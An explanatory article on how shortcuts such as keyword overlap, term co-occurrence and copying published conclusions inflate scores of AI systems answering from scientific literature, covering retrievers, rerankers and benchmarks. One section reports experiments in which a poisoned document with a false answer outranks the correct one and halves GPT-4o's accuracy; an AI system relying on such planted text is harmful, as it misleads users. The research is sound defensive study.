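# Keyword and Co-occurrence Shortcuts in Tests of AI Systems That Answer from Scientific Literature

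## How AI systems answer from published papers, and where shortcuts enter

A literature-grounded system is an AI system that answers questions from published papers, which it finds by searching or receives with the question. Scientists use these systems to survey a field, and doctors and patients use them to look up treatments. OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit search many sources and write a report from what they find, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Universities and non-profit laboratories have also built open systems for scientific literature alone.

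Developers test these systems on sets of questions paired with the documents or answers that the test's makers accept as right. A high score should mean that the system found the relevant studies and judged what they show, but a system can also score well by using shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue or procedure that gives the right answer on a test's items without the ability that the makers wanted to measure. For example, the accepted paper may share so many words with the question that matching words is enough to find it, or two terms may appear together so often in print that guessing that they are linked is usually right.

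The idea of shortcut learning is older than literature-grounded systems. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviewed findings that language models had learned surface patterns in their training data, such as the word "not" as a sign of contradiction, and were less accurate on data without those patterns. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but was responding to its handler's involuntary cues.

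### From the question to the answer

OpenScholar, an open system from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, illustrates the usual steps. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) split the text of 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks, producing 234 million passages. For each question, the system collects candidates from three sources. Its own retriever returns the 100 passages closest to the question. A language model turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers that handles long questions poorly, and the system takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword. A web search limited to academic sites adds ten more results.

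Retrieval can leave several hundred passages, too many for a language model to read well. A model called a reranker compares each passage with the question, reorders the passages and passes on the best. The language model then drafts an answer with citations and writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies missing material, the system searches again before it revises. Finally, the model checks that the retrieved passages support each statement that needs a citation.

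Retrieval should miss as few useful passages as possible, and reranking should put those passages where the model will read them. Reading should establish what each study found, and the answer should combine those findings. Errors in one step carry over to the next. *DeepEra* (2026) describes passages that are similar in meaning to the question but logically misleading, and that still reach the model writing the answer.

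Newer systems repeat the loop many times. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) reports that DR Tulu, Ai2's successor system, adds multi-step search to the approach. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), one agent plans the searches, several others read documents in parallel and extract evidence, and another merges the extracts into short reports. The planning agent then looks for gaps.

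More searching gives a system more chances to find the right study, but the queries used to match documents also move further from the user's question. The reranker in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) orders documents by how well they match the agent's current sub-query, not the original question. If the sub-query drops a condition, such as the patients' age, a document can match it perfectly without answering the user's question. Agents' queries also differ in form from the natural-language questions used to train many rankers, a mismatch that *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) sets out to study.

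### BM25 and a worked example

Much retrieval still starts with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the question words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, still use it as a baseline for newer retrievers. In the version that Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give, the score of a document *d* for a question *q* is:

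$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over every term *t* that occurs in both the question and the document. The collection has *N* documents, and df(*t*) of them contain the term, so the logarithm is large for rare words and small for common ones. The term occurs tf(*t*,*d*) times in the document, which has length *l_d*, and *L* is the average document length in the collection.

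The remaining settings are *k*₁ and *b*. The higher *k*₁ is, the more each repetition of a word keeps adding to the score. The value of *b* ranges from 0, which ignores document length, to 1, which fully corrects for it. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) suggests values of *k*₁ between 1.2 and 2 and of *b* between 0.5 and 0.8 for many circumstances. The logarithm is negative for a word that occurs in more than half the documents. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* gives the usual remedies, which are to drop very common words beforehand or set a floor of zero.

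Suppose someone asks "Does aspirin prevent heart attacks?" of a collection of 100,000 abstracts. Two of them, both invented, read as follows:

- **Protocol:** "Does aspirin prevent heart attacks? Protocol for a trial of aspirin and a first heart attack. Recruitment has not begun."
- **Trial:** "Acetylsalicylic acid, given daily to patients with heart disease, lowered the rate of myocardial infarction by a fifth against placebo."

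Acetylsalicylic acid is aspirin, and a myocardial infarction is a heart attack. The search software drops "does" and treats "attacks" and "attack" as one word. Assume that *k*₁ is 1.2, *b* is 0.75, and each abstract has the average length of 20 words, so length makes no difference. One occurrence of a word then multiplies its rarity weight (the natural logarithm in the formula) by 1, and two occurrences multiply it by 1.375.

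| Question word | Abstracts containing it | Rarity weight | Count in protocol | Protocol's points | Count in trial | Trial's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 500 | 5.3 | 2 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |
| prevent | 10,000 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| heart | 5,000 | 2.9 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| attack | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **19.8** | | **2.9** |

The protocol, which reports no result, scores almost seven times as high as the trial that answers the question. Repetition could not close the gap, because with these settings no word can add more than 2.2 times its rarity weight to the score. A trial abstract with "heart" in every line would still score below 6.5 points. The direction of a finding doesn't affect the score either. In abstracts of equal length, "aspirin prevented heart attacks" and "aspirin did not prevent heart attacks" get the same points because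 "not" is not in the question.

BM25 relies on word matches by design. Robertson and Zaragoza derive it from an estimate of the probability that a document is relevant, and they suggest reading "relevant" as meaning that the user would like to be pointed to the document. Occurrences of a word count as evidence that the document is about the thing the word names. Each extra occurrence adds less, because an abstract that mentions aspirin a few times is already plainly about aspirin. Robertson and Zaragoza also assume that a reader can judge each document's relevance without looking at any other document, though they concede that this is arguable. The assumption matters a good deal for scientific evidence, because a reader can't tell from any single trial whether ten trials agree.

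### Dense retrieval and reranking

Information retrieval researchers call what happened to the trial the vocabulary mismatch problem. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a searcher wants a "tragic love story", but Shakespeare wrote about "star-crossed lovers". Adjusting word weights doesn't help when the query and the text use different words.

Dense retrieval was the most promising way out. A dense retriever turns questions and documents into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how close their vectors lie to the question's. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used one neural network, *E_Q*, for questions and another, *E_P*, for passages. Each produces 768 numbers. The similarity of a question and a passage is the dot product of their vectors, that is, the sum of the products of matching entries:

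$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, so only the question needs encoding when a user asks it. In training, the networks see a question with one right passage, *p*⁺, and several wrong ones, *p*⁻. The training procedure adjusts them to reduce this quantity:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

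The training loss falls as the right passage moves closer to the question than the wrong ones. One of the wrong passages is a hard negative, an item chosen or built to resemble a right one. BM25 ranks this passage high because it shares words with the question, but it lacks the answer. Training therefore directly discourages reliance on shared words. Karpukhin and colleagues expected their retriever to connect a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage about "the villain Sauron". By the same reasoning, a retriever should place "acetylsalicylic acid" near "aspirin", and the trial near the question.

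A vector close to the question's indicates only that the passage resembles the question, and the protocol is as much about aspirin and heart attacks as the trial is. Keyword overlap also affected the training data. For three of their question sets, Karpukhin and colleagues had answers but no matching passages, so they used BM25's highest-ranked passage containing the answer as the correct one. A passage that put the answer in unfamiliar words was therefore less likely to become a training example.

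A reranker can do more, because it processes the question and the passage together instead of compressing each into a vector separately. This is too slow for millions of passages, so the reranker works on a short list. Some recent rerankers are large language models that take a list of candidates and write out their identifiers in a new order, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues describe. Such a model could in principle rank the protocol lower because it reports no result.

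How a system ranks passages depends on what its makers count as relevant. To train OpenScholar's reranker, Asai and colleagues had a language model rate passages from 1 to 5 for relevance to a question, and used the clear cases. The system then adds a component for how often other papers cite the source. The resulting score reflects topic and citations, with no separate term for how well the researchers ran the study. Some developers add one. The biomedical agent in *Medea* scores each paper for study type as well as topical relevance, after search and before synthesis.

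### What weighing evidence involves

A system that has successfully retrieved ten trials of aspirin must still draw a conclusion from them. People who do this work professionally write systematic reviews, which gather all eligible research on a question by a stated protocol and draw a conclusion from it. The best-known collection in health is the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) describe how Cochrane reviewers identify the relevant studies, which may number a few or several hundred, appraise their quality, reconcile conflicting findings, and write a conclusion of about a paragraph.

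The first step is to decide which studies are eligible. Reviewers commonly define a question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO). If the question concerns first heart attacks, a trial in people who have already had one is ineligible, even if its title closely matches the question.

Reviewers next consider study design. A randomised trial assigns aspirin by chance, whereas in an observational study the people who choose to take it may differ from the rest in diet, income or health. Reviewers then look for risk of bias, meaning features of a study's conduct that could push its result in one direction, such as patients knowing which pill they had or many dropping out. A large study can still have these problems, and its size then only makes a wrong answer look precise.

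A common method of meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies, gives larger studies more influence. It weights each result by one over the square of its standard error, a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as studies grow. Suppose a large trial finds 20 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 5, and a small one finds 10 more, with a standard error of 20. Counting papers would give a tie, but this method gives the large trial 16 times as much weight, and the pooled estimate is about 18 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people.

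That calculation assumes that the two trials measured the same thing in comparable people. Reviewers therefore also check how consistent the results are and whether dose or population might explain any differences. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* notes that in fields where studies use different methods, there may be no common scale. The usual alternative is a prose review, which others may find hard to replicate.

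The question contains little of the information needed for these judgements. Someone who asks whether aspirin prevents heart attacks doesn't usually mention allocation, drop-outs or standard errors, so matching the question to a paper, by words or by vectors, is almost no help in assessing them.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most of the scores for this kind of work rest on two proportions. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of all the right items that the system found. If a collection holds 8 eligible trials and a system returns 10 papers, 4 of them eligible, its precision is 4/10, or 0.40, and its recall is 4/8, or 0.50. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

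$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The F1 here is 0.44. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, a system can't score well by returning everything. A system that returned 1,000 papers, including all 8 trials, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.008, and its F1 would be about 0.016.

The same measures work for written answers once someone splits the text into single facts. Jung and colleagues compute recall as the share of the reference conclusion's facts that the system's answer supports. They compute precision with a penalty for contradictions, as the share of the answer's facts that the published review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. An answer with ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts two, has a precision of 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48.

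All of these figures depend on what the test's makers accept as right. Karpukhin and colleagues, for instance, score a retriever by how often its top passages contain a string that answers the question. That is sensible for trivia, where the string is the answer, but a passage retrieved for a medical question may contain the word "aspirin" without giving any reason to believe a claim about aspirin.

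### Three routes to an undeserved score

The shortcut in the worked example is keyword overlap, the words a question and a document share. It enters at retrieval and reranking. If the accepted paper happens to be the one that repeats the question's words, a system earns full marks for matching them, and we can't tell from the score whether it would have found a trial that used different words or passed over a protocol with no results.

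Two terms co-occur when they appear in the same sentence, abstract or document, whatever the text says about them. A co-occurrence shortcut relies on such pairings in the literature, and the question may share no wording with any particular paper. If a thousand abstracts mention aspirin and heart attacks together, "aspirin affects heart attacks" is a good guess, even if some of those abstracts report no effect. A language model can learn such a pairing from its training text, so it can answer correctly without retrieving any papers.

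The remaining shortcut is to find a ready-made answer. If a test takes its reference conclusions from published reviews and the system can search the web, it may find the review and repeat it. The answer may be correct, well sourced and useful to a patient, but the system has not weighed the trials itself, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. One response is clean-room evaluation, which lets the system search but blocks sources that already contain the reference answer.

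Jung and colleagues use the phrase "shortcut retrieval" only for this last route. Here it means, more broadly, reaching an accepted document or answer by a surface match to the question, without assessing what the evidence shows. The match may be through shared words, terms that often appear together in publications, or a published conclusion on the same question. These routes require different changes to a test. Rewording the questions removes keyword overlap but leaves the published review available, and blocking the review does not remove an association the model learned in training. Researchers also disagree about when to call such a correlation "spurious", since words that match a question often do lead to its answer.

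## Retrievers that rank a matching name above the answer

A dense retriever compares vectors instead of words, so it should be able to rank a passage that answers a question in different words above one that only repeats the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether six dense retrievers do this. They used text from Wikipedia, where a single sentence often contains the whole answer. This let them change one feature of a document at a time, though scientific findings are rarely so compact.

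### Pairs of documents that differ in one respect

The documents come from Re-DocRED, a dataset for relation extraction, which is the task of finding facts in text and recording them in a fixed form. Each fact is a triplet of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). The dataset also identifies the sentences that support each fact.

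Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a question template for each relation. "Educated at" becomes "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the tail entity is the answer. They kept only questions where one sentence in the article names both entities and supplies the evidence. Because they knew which sentence held the answer, they could move it, remove it or put other text around it. The resulting dataset has 250 questions for each of six settings, with two documents per question.

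| Setting | First document | Second document | Which contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | Uses the question's short form of the name | Uses a longer form of the name | Both |
| Repeated name | Evidence sentence, then two sentences that repeat the name | Evidence sentence, then two sentences without the name | Both |
| Early position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end | Both |
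| Short document | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence followed by more of the article | Both |
| Answer present | Evidence sentence, then filler | Sentence with the name but no answer, then the same filler | First only |
| Combined | The name twice, then a sentence with the name but no answer | Evidence sentence in the middle of eight unrelated sentences | Second only |

One question in the exact-name setting asks when Seyhun was born. Both documents describe the same Iranian architect and give his date of birth as 22 August 1920. The first uses the question's spelling, Seyhun, and the second uses Houshang Seyhoun. A retriever that treated both names as the same person would give the documents similar scores.

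### What the t-statistic measures

For each question, Fayyaz and colleagues subtract the second document's score from the first's. They then divide the average difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *n* is the number of questions, 250. A positive *t* means the first document scored higher on average. If the feature made no difference, *t* would be above 1.97 or below −1.97 less than 5% of the time.

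Dividing by the standard error makes results comparable across retrievers with different scoring scales. With 250 pairs, a *t* of about 15.8 (the square root of 250) means that the average difference is as large as the standard deviation of the differences. A large *t* therefore shows that an effect is consistent, but not how far it would move a document in the search results. A gap of 0.02 in every pair would give a very large *t*, but it might not change any rankings if the other documents in the collection scored much lower.

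### Names, repetition, position and length

All six retrievers scored documents with the exact name higher. The *t*-statistics ran from 13.3 to 17.2, so the average difference was roughly as large as the standard deviation. Documents that repeated the name also scored higher, but the effect was weaker. Moving the evidence sentence away from the start lowered a document's score, and so did adding more of the article after it.

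Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the length effect to compression into a single vector, in which unrelated sentences dilute the part that answers the question.

These preferences may not be faults. In all four settings both documents contain the answer, so either is a correct result. A reader may well prefer the single sentence to the long article, and an exact name is some evidence that a document is about the right person. BM25 favors repeated words and short documents by design.

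In the fifth setting, Dragon+ and Dragon RoBERTa, the strongest of the six retrievers on an ordinary question-answering test, scored documents clearly higher when they contained the answer. The basic version of Contriever, trained without labelled questions, tended to score such documents lower. Across the retrievers, the presence of the answer often had a less consistent effect than the name, length or position of the text. If enough other features favoured it, a document without the answer could therefore outrank one that had it.

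### When all the cues point to the wrong document

The combined setting tests whether a retriever ranks a matching name above the answer. One of its questions asks who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The wrong document, or foil, gives the title twice and then a sentence on the game's mixed reviews. The right document names Ubisoft as the publisher in one sentence, surrounded by text about a town in Nigeria.

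The six retrievers scored the right document higher in only one to six of the 250 pairs (0.4% to 2.4%). Choosing at random would give 50%. Fayyaz and colleagues also tested two models that need more computation. ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for each piece of a word instead of one for the whole document, scored the right document higher in 7.6% of pairs, and the much larger ReasonIR-8B did so in 8.0%.

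These figures show that the cues can overwhelm the answer, but they don't measure how often this happens in a real search. Few real documents switch from a Nigerian town to a video game and back, and it is partly reasonable for a retriever to rank such a text as off-topic. The foil also combines every advantage. A smaller analysis of 60 retrieval errors, which Fayyaz and colleagues made before designing the pairs, is a better guide to ordinary failures. Of those errors, 55% involved a long document, 32% a missing answer and 18% a mismatch in wording, with some errors in more than one group.

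Many search systems rewrite the user's question before retrieval, which could reduce the influence of its exact words. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same dataset of pairs. When a language model rephrased the questions, the average size of *t* across six retrievers and four biases fell from 8.7 to 4.0. On the combined pairs, however, rephrasing made no difference to two of the three retrievers tested, and raised the third, COCO-DR, only from 2.0% to 3.6%.

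Goyal and colleagues argue that *t* fell partly because rephrasing made the scores noisier. Noisier scores increase the standard error, which lowers *t* even if the retriever is just as sensitive to the cue. The correlation between a document's score and the words it shared with the question in fact rose by 7% after rephrasing.

Another method, HyDE, did better. A language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches for documents similar to that passage. With HyDE, COCO-DR chose correctly in 20% of the combined pairs. This rose to 26%, the best result but still well below chance, when Goyal and colleagues first trained the language model on the article behind each pair. A real system wouldn't know which article that was.

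### How the wrong document affects the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues next gave the documents and questions to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They also added a poisoned version of the foil, with a sentence that gives a false answer, such as Electronic Arts as the video game's publisher. Five of the six retrievers scored the poisoned document above the right one in every pair, and the basic Contriever did so in 98.8% of pairs.

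| Document given to the model | GPT-4o mini, correct answers | GPT-4o, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil without an answer | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Foil with a false answer | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Document with the right answer | 88.0% | 93.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a 34% performance drop compared with no documents. This drop is in percentage points, from 64.8% to 30.8% for GPT-4o, which lost more than half of its correct answers. The false sentence accounts for nearly all of the drop. The foil without an answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2 points, partly because the model sometimes replied that the document lacked the information.

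The difference in accuracy between the right document and the foil was larger, at about 31 points. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly with the right document and 62.8% with the foil. This comparison is closer to a literature search that returns a trial's protocol instead of its results. But it assumes that the model receives one document, whereas literature-grounded systems usually pass on several, which may include the right one.

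### Why shared words survive in the vectors

An earlier paper, *What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2022), gives one reason why vectors remain sensitive to wording. It examines DPR, the dense retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues. DPR started out as BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT's final component, the prediction head, converts a vector into a probability for every word or word piece in its vocabulary.

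DPR doesn't use the prediction head, and its training left the head unchanged. Ram and colleagues took the vectors that DPR produces for questions and passages and ran them through the head anyway. They call the result a vocabulary projection. For a vector *e*, the probability of vocabulary item *i* is:

$$P(i\mid e)=\frac{\exp\left(v_i^{\top}g(e)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(v_j^{\top}g(e)\right)}$$

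Here *v_i* is BERT's stored vector for the item, and *g* is a transformation inside the head. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The most probable words were often easy to relate to the text, even though BERT had never learned to predict words from a vector for an entire passage.

Ram and colleagues looked at the words that a question shares with the passage that answers it, leaving out very common words. DPR's training raised the share of these words that were among the 20 most probable for the question's vector from 16% to 63%. For the passage's vector, the share rose from 8% to 53%. After training, the most probable word appeared in both the question and the passage for 71% of questions.

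Training thus made the shared words more prominent, even though Karpukhin and colleagues had included wrong passages that BM25 ranked high in the training data. A likely reason is that most of the wrong passages answered unrelated questions, so shared words still helped to identify the right one.

Giving too little weight to the exact words of an uncommon name can be just as harmful. For the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", the word "michael" ranked low in the projection of the right passage, and DPR failed to retrieve it. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. When they added information about the individual words back into the vectors, DPR found a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 65.4% of questions in a set about named entities, up from 49.7%. BM25 reached 71.4%.

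The projections also contained useful words missing from the question. When a question asked how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the projection included "justices", the usual term, and "nine", the answer. A vector that contains the expected answer can help find a passage that confirms it, but it may also match passages that mention the answer for some other reason.

### Searching for the expected answer

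Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested this second possibility on eight retrievers, including DPR, Contriever and two sizes of the more recent Qwen3-Embedding. They again used facts in triplet form and built one-sentence passages from templates.

One question asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The dataset's answer is India, and the experimenters drew Bulgaria as an alternative from the answers to other citizenship questions. To find out which answer a retriever's underlying model rates as more likely, they gave the model the words "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and applied its original prediction head, much as Ram and colleagues had done. Their measure is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers:

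$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

If the model gave India a probability of 20% and Bulgaria 0.2%, *x* would be the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. Avigad and colleagues kept only cases where *x* was above zero, meaning the model gave the dataset's answer the higher probability, and sampled 1,000 of these for each retriever.

In the first comparison, both passages are about citizenship, but one names India and the other Bulgaria. If the country made no difference, each would rank first half the time. The second compares a passage stating that Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria with one stating that he died in India. Only the Bulgaria passage is about citizenship, so a retriever that matched the relation in the question would never rank the India passage first.

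| Retriever | Expected answer ranked first, both passages on the right relation | Expected answer ranked first, but on the wrong relation |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Spider | 66.9% | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

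All eight retrievers favoured the expected answer when both passages were on the right relation. When the passage with the expected answer was on the wrong relation, only E5-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored it higher more than half the time. But in both comparisons, every retriever's scores shifted further towards the expected answer as *x* increased. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the wrong-relation passage higher 55% of the time in the half of cases with lower *x* and 75% of the time in the half with higher *x*. The newest and largest model was the most affected, and Avigad and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models learn more facts.

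The wrong-relation figures depend heavily on the relation. When a question asked for something's country, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the wrong-relation passage first 97.7% of the time. The substitutes included the location of an organisation's headquarters, which is a fair clue to its country, so a sensible reader would find some of the passages counted as errors helpful. For places of birth, where the substitutes included the place of death, the figure was 41.1%. For diplomatic relations, where the substitute was a shared border, it was zero.

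The citizenship example has a similar difficulty. The experimenters didn't assume the alternative was true, so a retriever that favours India may simply be favouring the truth. Avigad and colleagues dealt with this in a further test on natural passages, using questions with several correct answers. Every retriever they tested still tended to rank evidence for an answer the model rated likely above evidence for correct answers it rated unlikely.

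Avigad and colleagues give the example of a condition with several treatments, where a retriever may favour the most popular one. A search of the scientific literature could then return more studies of that treatment before anyone has compared the results.

### Newer models and scientific text

Most of the retrievers in Fayyaz and colleagues' main test date from 2021 to 2023. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) tested two newer embedding models, gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on 500 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, the right result was an equivalent problem in different words. The collection of 117,088 items also contained decoys that kept the original wording but changed the mathematics.

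When the right problem was lightly disguised, the Gemini model ranked it first 12.2% of the time and the Qwen model 8.6%. When it was heavily disguised, neither model ranked it first. In at least 95% of the misses, the top-ranked item shared more surface text with the query than the right one. One top-ranked item was identical to the original except for a reversed inequality sign.

The right problem was in the top ten at least 95% of the time with light disguise, but with heavy disguise this fell to 55.4% for the Gemini model and 21.0% for the Qwen model. A reranker could correct some of the rankings, but only if the right problem reached its short list.

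Rashid and Kellis also ran a test without planted decoys, on records of simulated household tasks. A result counted as correct only if it showed the same kind of task with a different object and a different container. The two newer models ranked such a record first 11.0% and 8.5% of the time, below the 14.1% expected by chance. When any record of the same kind of task counted, the figures rose to about 75%. So most of the apparent failures were records of the right kind of task that also matched the object or the container, and a user might have been happy with them.

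Re-sorting each top ten by a simple measure of similar wording and length lowered accuracy on the lightly disguised mathematics problems, where the makers had designed the decoys to look right. It raised accuracy on the household tasks, where differences in wording were incidental. The same shortcut can therefore lower or raise a score, depending on how the makers chose the wrong answers.

Other recent work disagrees on how much the problem shrinks as models improve. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to produce better embeddings reduces the influence of shared words without removing it. *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of search in classical Arabic poetry, found that the more capable dense models depended less on shared words. That result comes from nine models, and the pattern appeared in only one of the two test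 sets.

There is less evidence from scientific text. *OntologyBench* (2026) tests whether retrievers can follow biomedical relations, such as the one between a disease and its genes. On the disease-gene task, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large ranked a correct result first for 9.2% of queries, compared with 7.6% for BM25. Its lead was larger when the task was to find a disease from a symptom or other trait, at 17.6% compared with 9.9%. Both methods often miss the relation, but these scores don't show whether matching names were the cause.

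*From Association to Causation* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. The researchers wrote short documents on eight themes, including a psychology experiment and two retrieval methods. For each theme, one document contained the answer and two repeated the query's keywords without answering it. The keyword-filled documents stayed at the top even after a trained reranker reordered the list. However, eight invented themes are too few to estimate how common this is in published papers.

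Scientific questions are also difficult for retrievers because two papers can study the same thing and reach opposite conclusions. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a search for arguments that support climate change. A document that refutes climate change may contain at least as many of the query's words as one that supports it, and its vector can be just as close to the query's.

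## Tests whose questions share few words with the evidence

Retrievers that favour matching names can still score well on a test whose accepted passages repeat the question's words. An obvious remedy is to write questions that share few words with the evidence, so that a system has to infer how the two are connected. Benchmarks that do this differ in how much overlap they remove and which other shortcuts they allow.

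### A needle without matching words

Avoiding shared words is simplest in tests of reading, where the model already has the evidence. A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. In many versions the question repeats some of the needle's words, so a model can find the sentence by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), short for "no literal matching", uses questions and needles with very few words in common.

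*Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example from the benchmark. In the needle, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in short texts, but only 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It evidently knew the linking facts, so most of the drop must come from the length of the text. The published version of *NoLiMa* reports that 11 models scored less than half their short-text scores at 32,000 tokens.

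*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the newest scores, from November 2026, for two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The paper's own method raised the two NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 4.0% at 32,000 tokens, or 8.3% with the new method. These results show that the problem persists in small models, but not how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

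NoLiMa is also a small test. *HeadMem* (2026) used NoLiMa's 58 combinations of needle and question, and placed each at five depths to get 290 samples per text length. A model that doesn't know one linking fact can therefore get five of those samples wrong.

Removing shared words doesn't remove co-occurrence. The Semper Opera House and Dresden appear together in many texts, and a model can pick Yuki because of that association. In this case the association is true, and models are meant to use it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to test whether models use the text they are given. Models must cite the needle as well as answer, and some texts contain a second needle that contradicts common knowledge. A model that relies on memory instead of the text should give wrong answers for the texts with a second needle.

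### Searching for what the question leaves out

The problem is harder for a retriever, because it has to find the evidence among thousands of documents. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether boiled seawater is drinkable. A useful document explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils, but may never mention drinking.

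*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for this kind of search, with 1,384 queries in 12 sets. Seven sets come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An annotator used a post as the query and looked for useful passages in the web pages that a well-rated answer linked to. Two PhD students in the field checked the choices, and a passage counted as correct only if all three agreed. In the other five sets, the task is to find programming documentation, or problems and theorems that share an algorithm or a principle with the query.

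For the StackExchange sets, annotators searched Google for the post's title or keywords and collected hard negatives, which are pages on the same topic that don't help to answer the post. A system that matches topics or words should often rank these pages above ones that do help.

Su and colleagues scored retrievers with nDCG@10, a measure that gives more credit for placing correct documents near the top of the first ten results:

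$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *r_i* is 1 if the document at rank *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't, and *Z* is the sum that a perfect ranking would produce. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. If a query has one correct document, the score is 100 when the document comes first, 50 when it comes third, and 0 when it is outside the top ten.

The best retriever on an established leaderboard scored 59.0 there but 18.3 on BRIGHT. Scores on BRIGHT rose by up to 12.2 points when a language model wrote out its reasoning about the query and the system searched with that text.

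*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for medicine. Its 876 queries fall into three tasks: finding references for an answer, finding evidence for a clinical decision, and finding earlier patients with the same diagnosis. In the third, the query describes symptoms and findings but omits the diagnosis that connects it to the correct documents.

BRIGHT counts a helpful passage as wrong if nobody linked to it. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write out the reasoning from each question to its answer, then ran several retrievers on the question, the answer and the reasoning. GPT-4o rated the most frequently retrieved documents on two scales from 0 to 10, one for relevance to the answer and one for support of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues counted documents with at least 8 on both as correct and discarded those with middling scores. Medical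 reviewers checked the result.

The best retriever, NV-Embed-v2, scored 31.4, about half of the 63.2 it scored on ordinary retrieval tests. BM25 averaged 15.1, higher than the 9.0 averaged by MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text. But BM25 scored 0.7 on the queries about which examination to order and 23.7 on those about treatment, so the benchmark removes far more of the useful word overlap in some sets of queries than in others.

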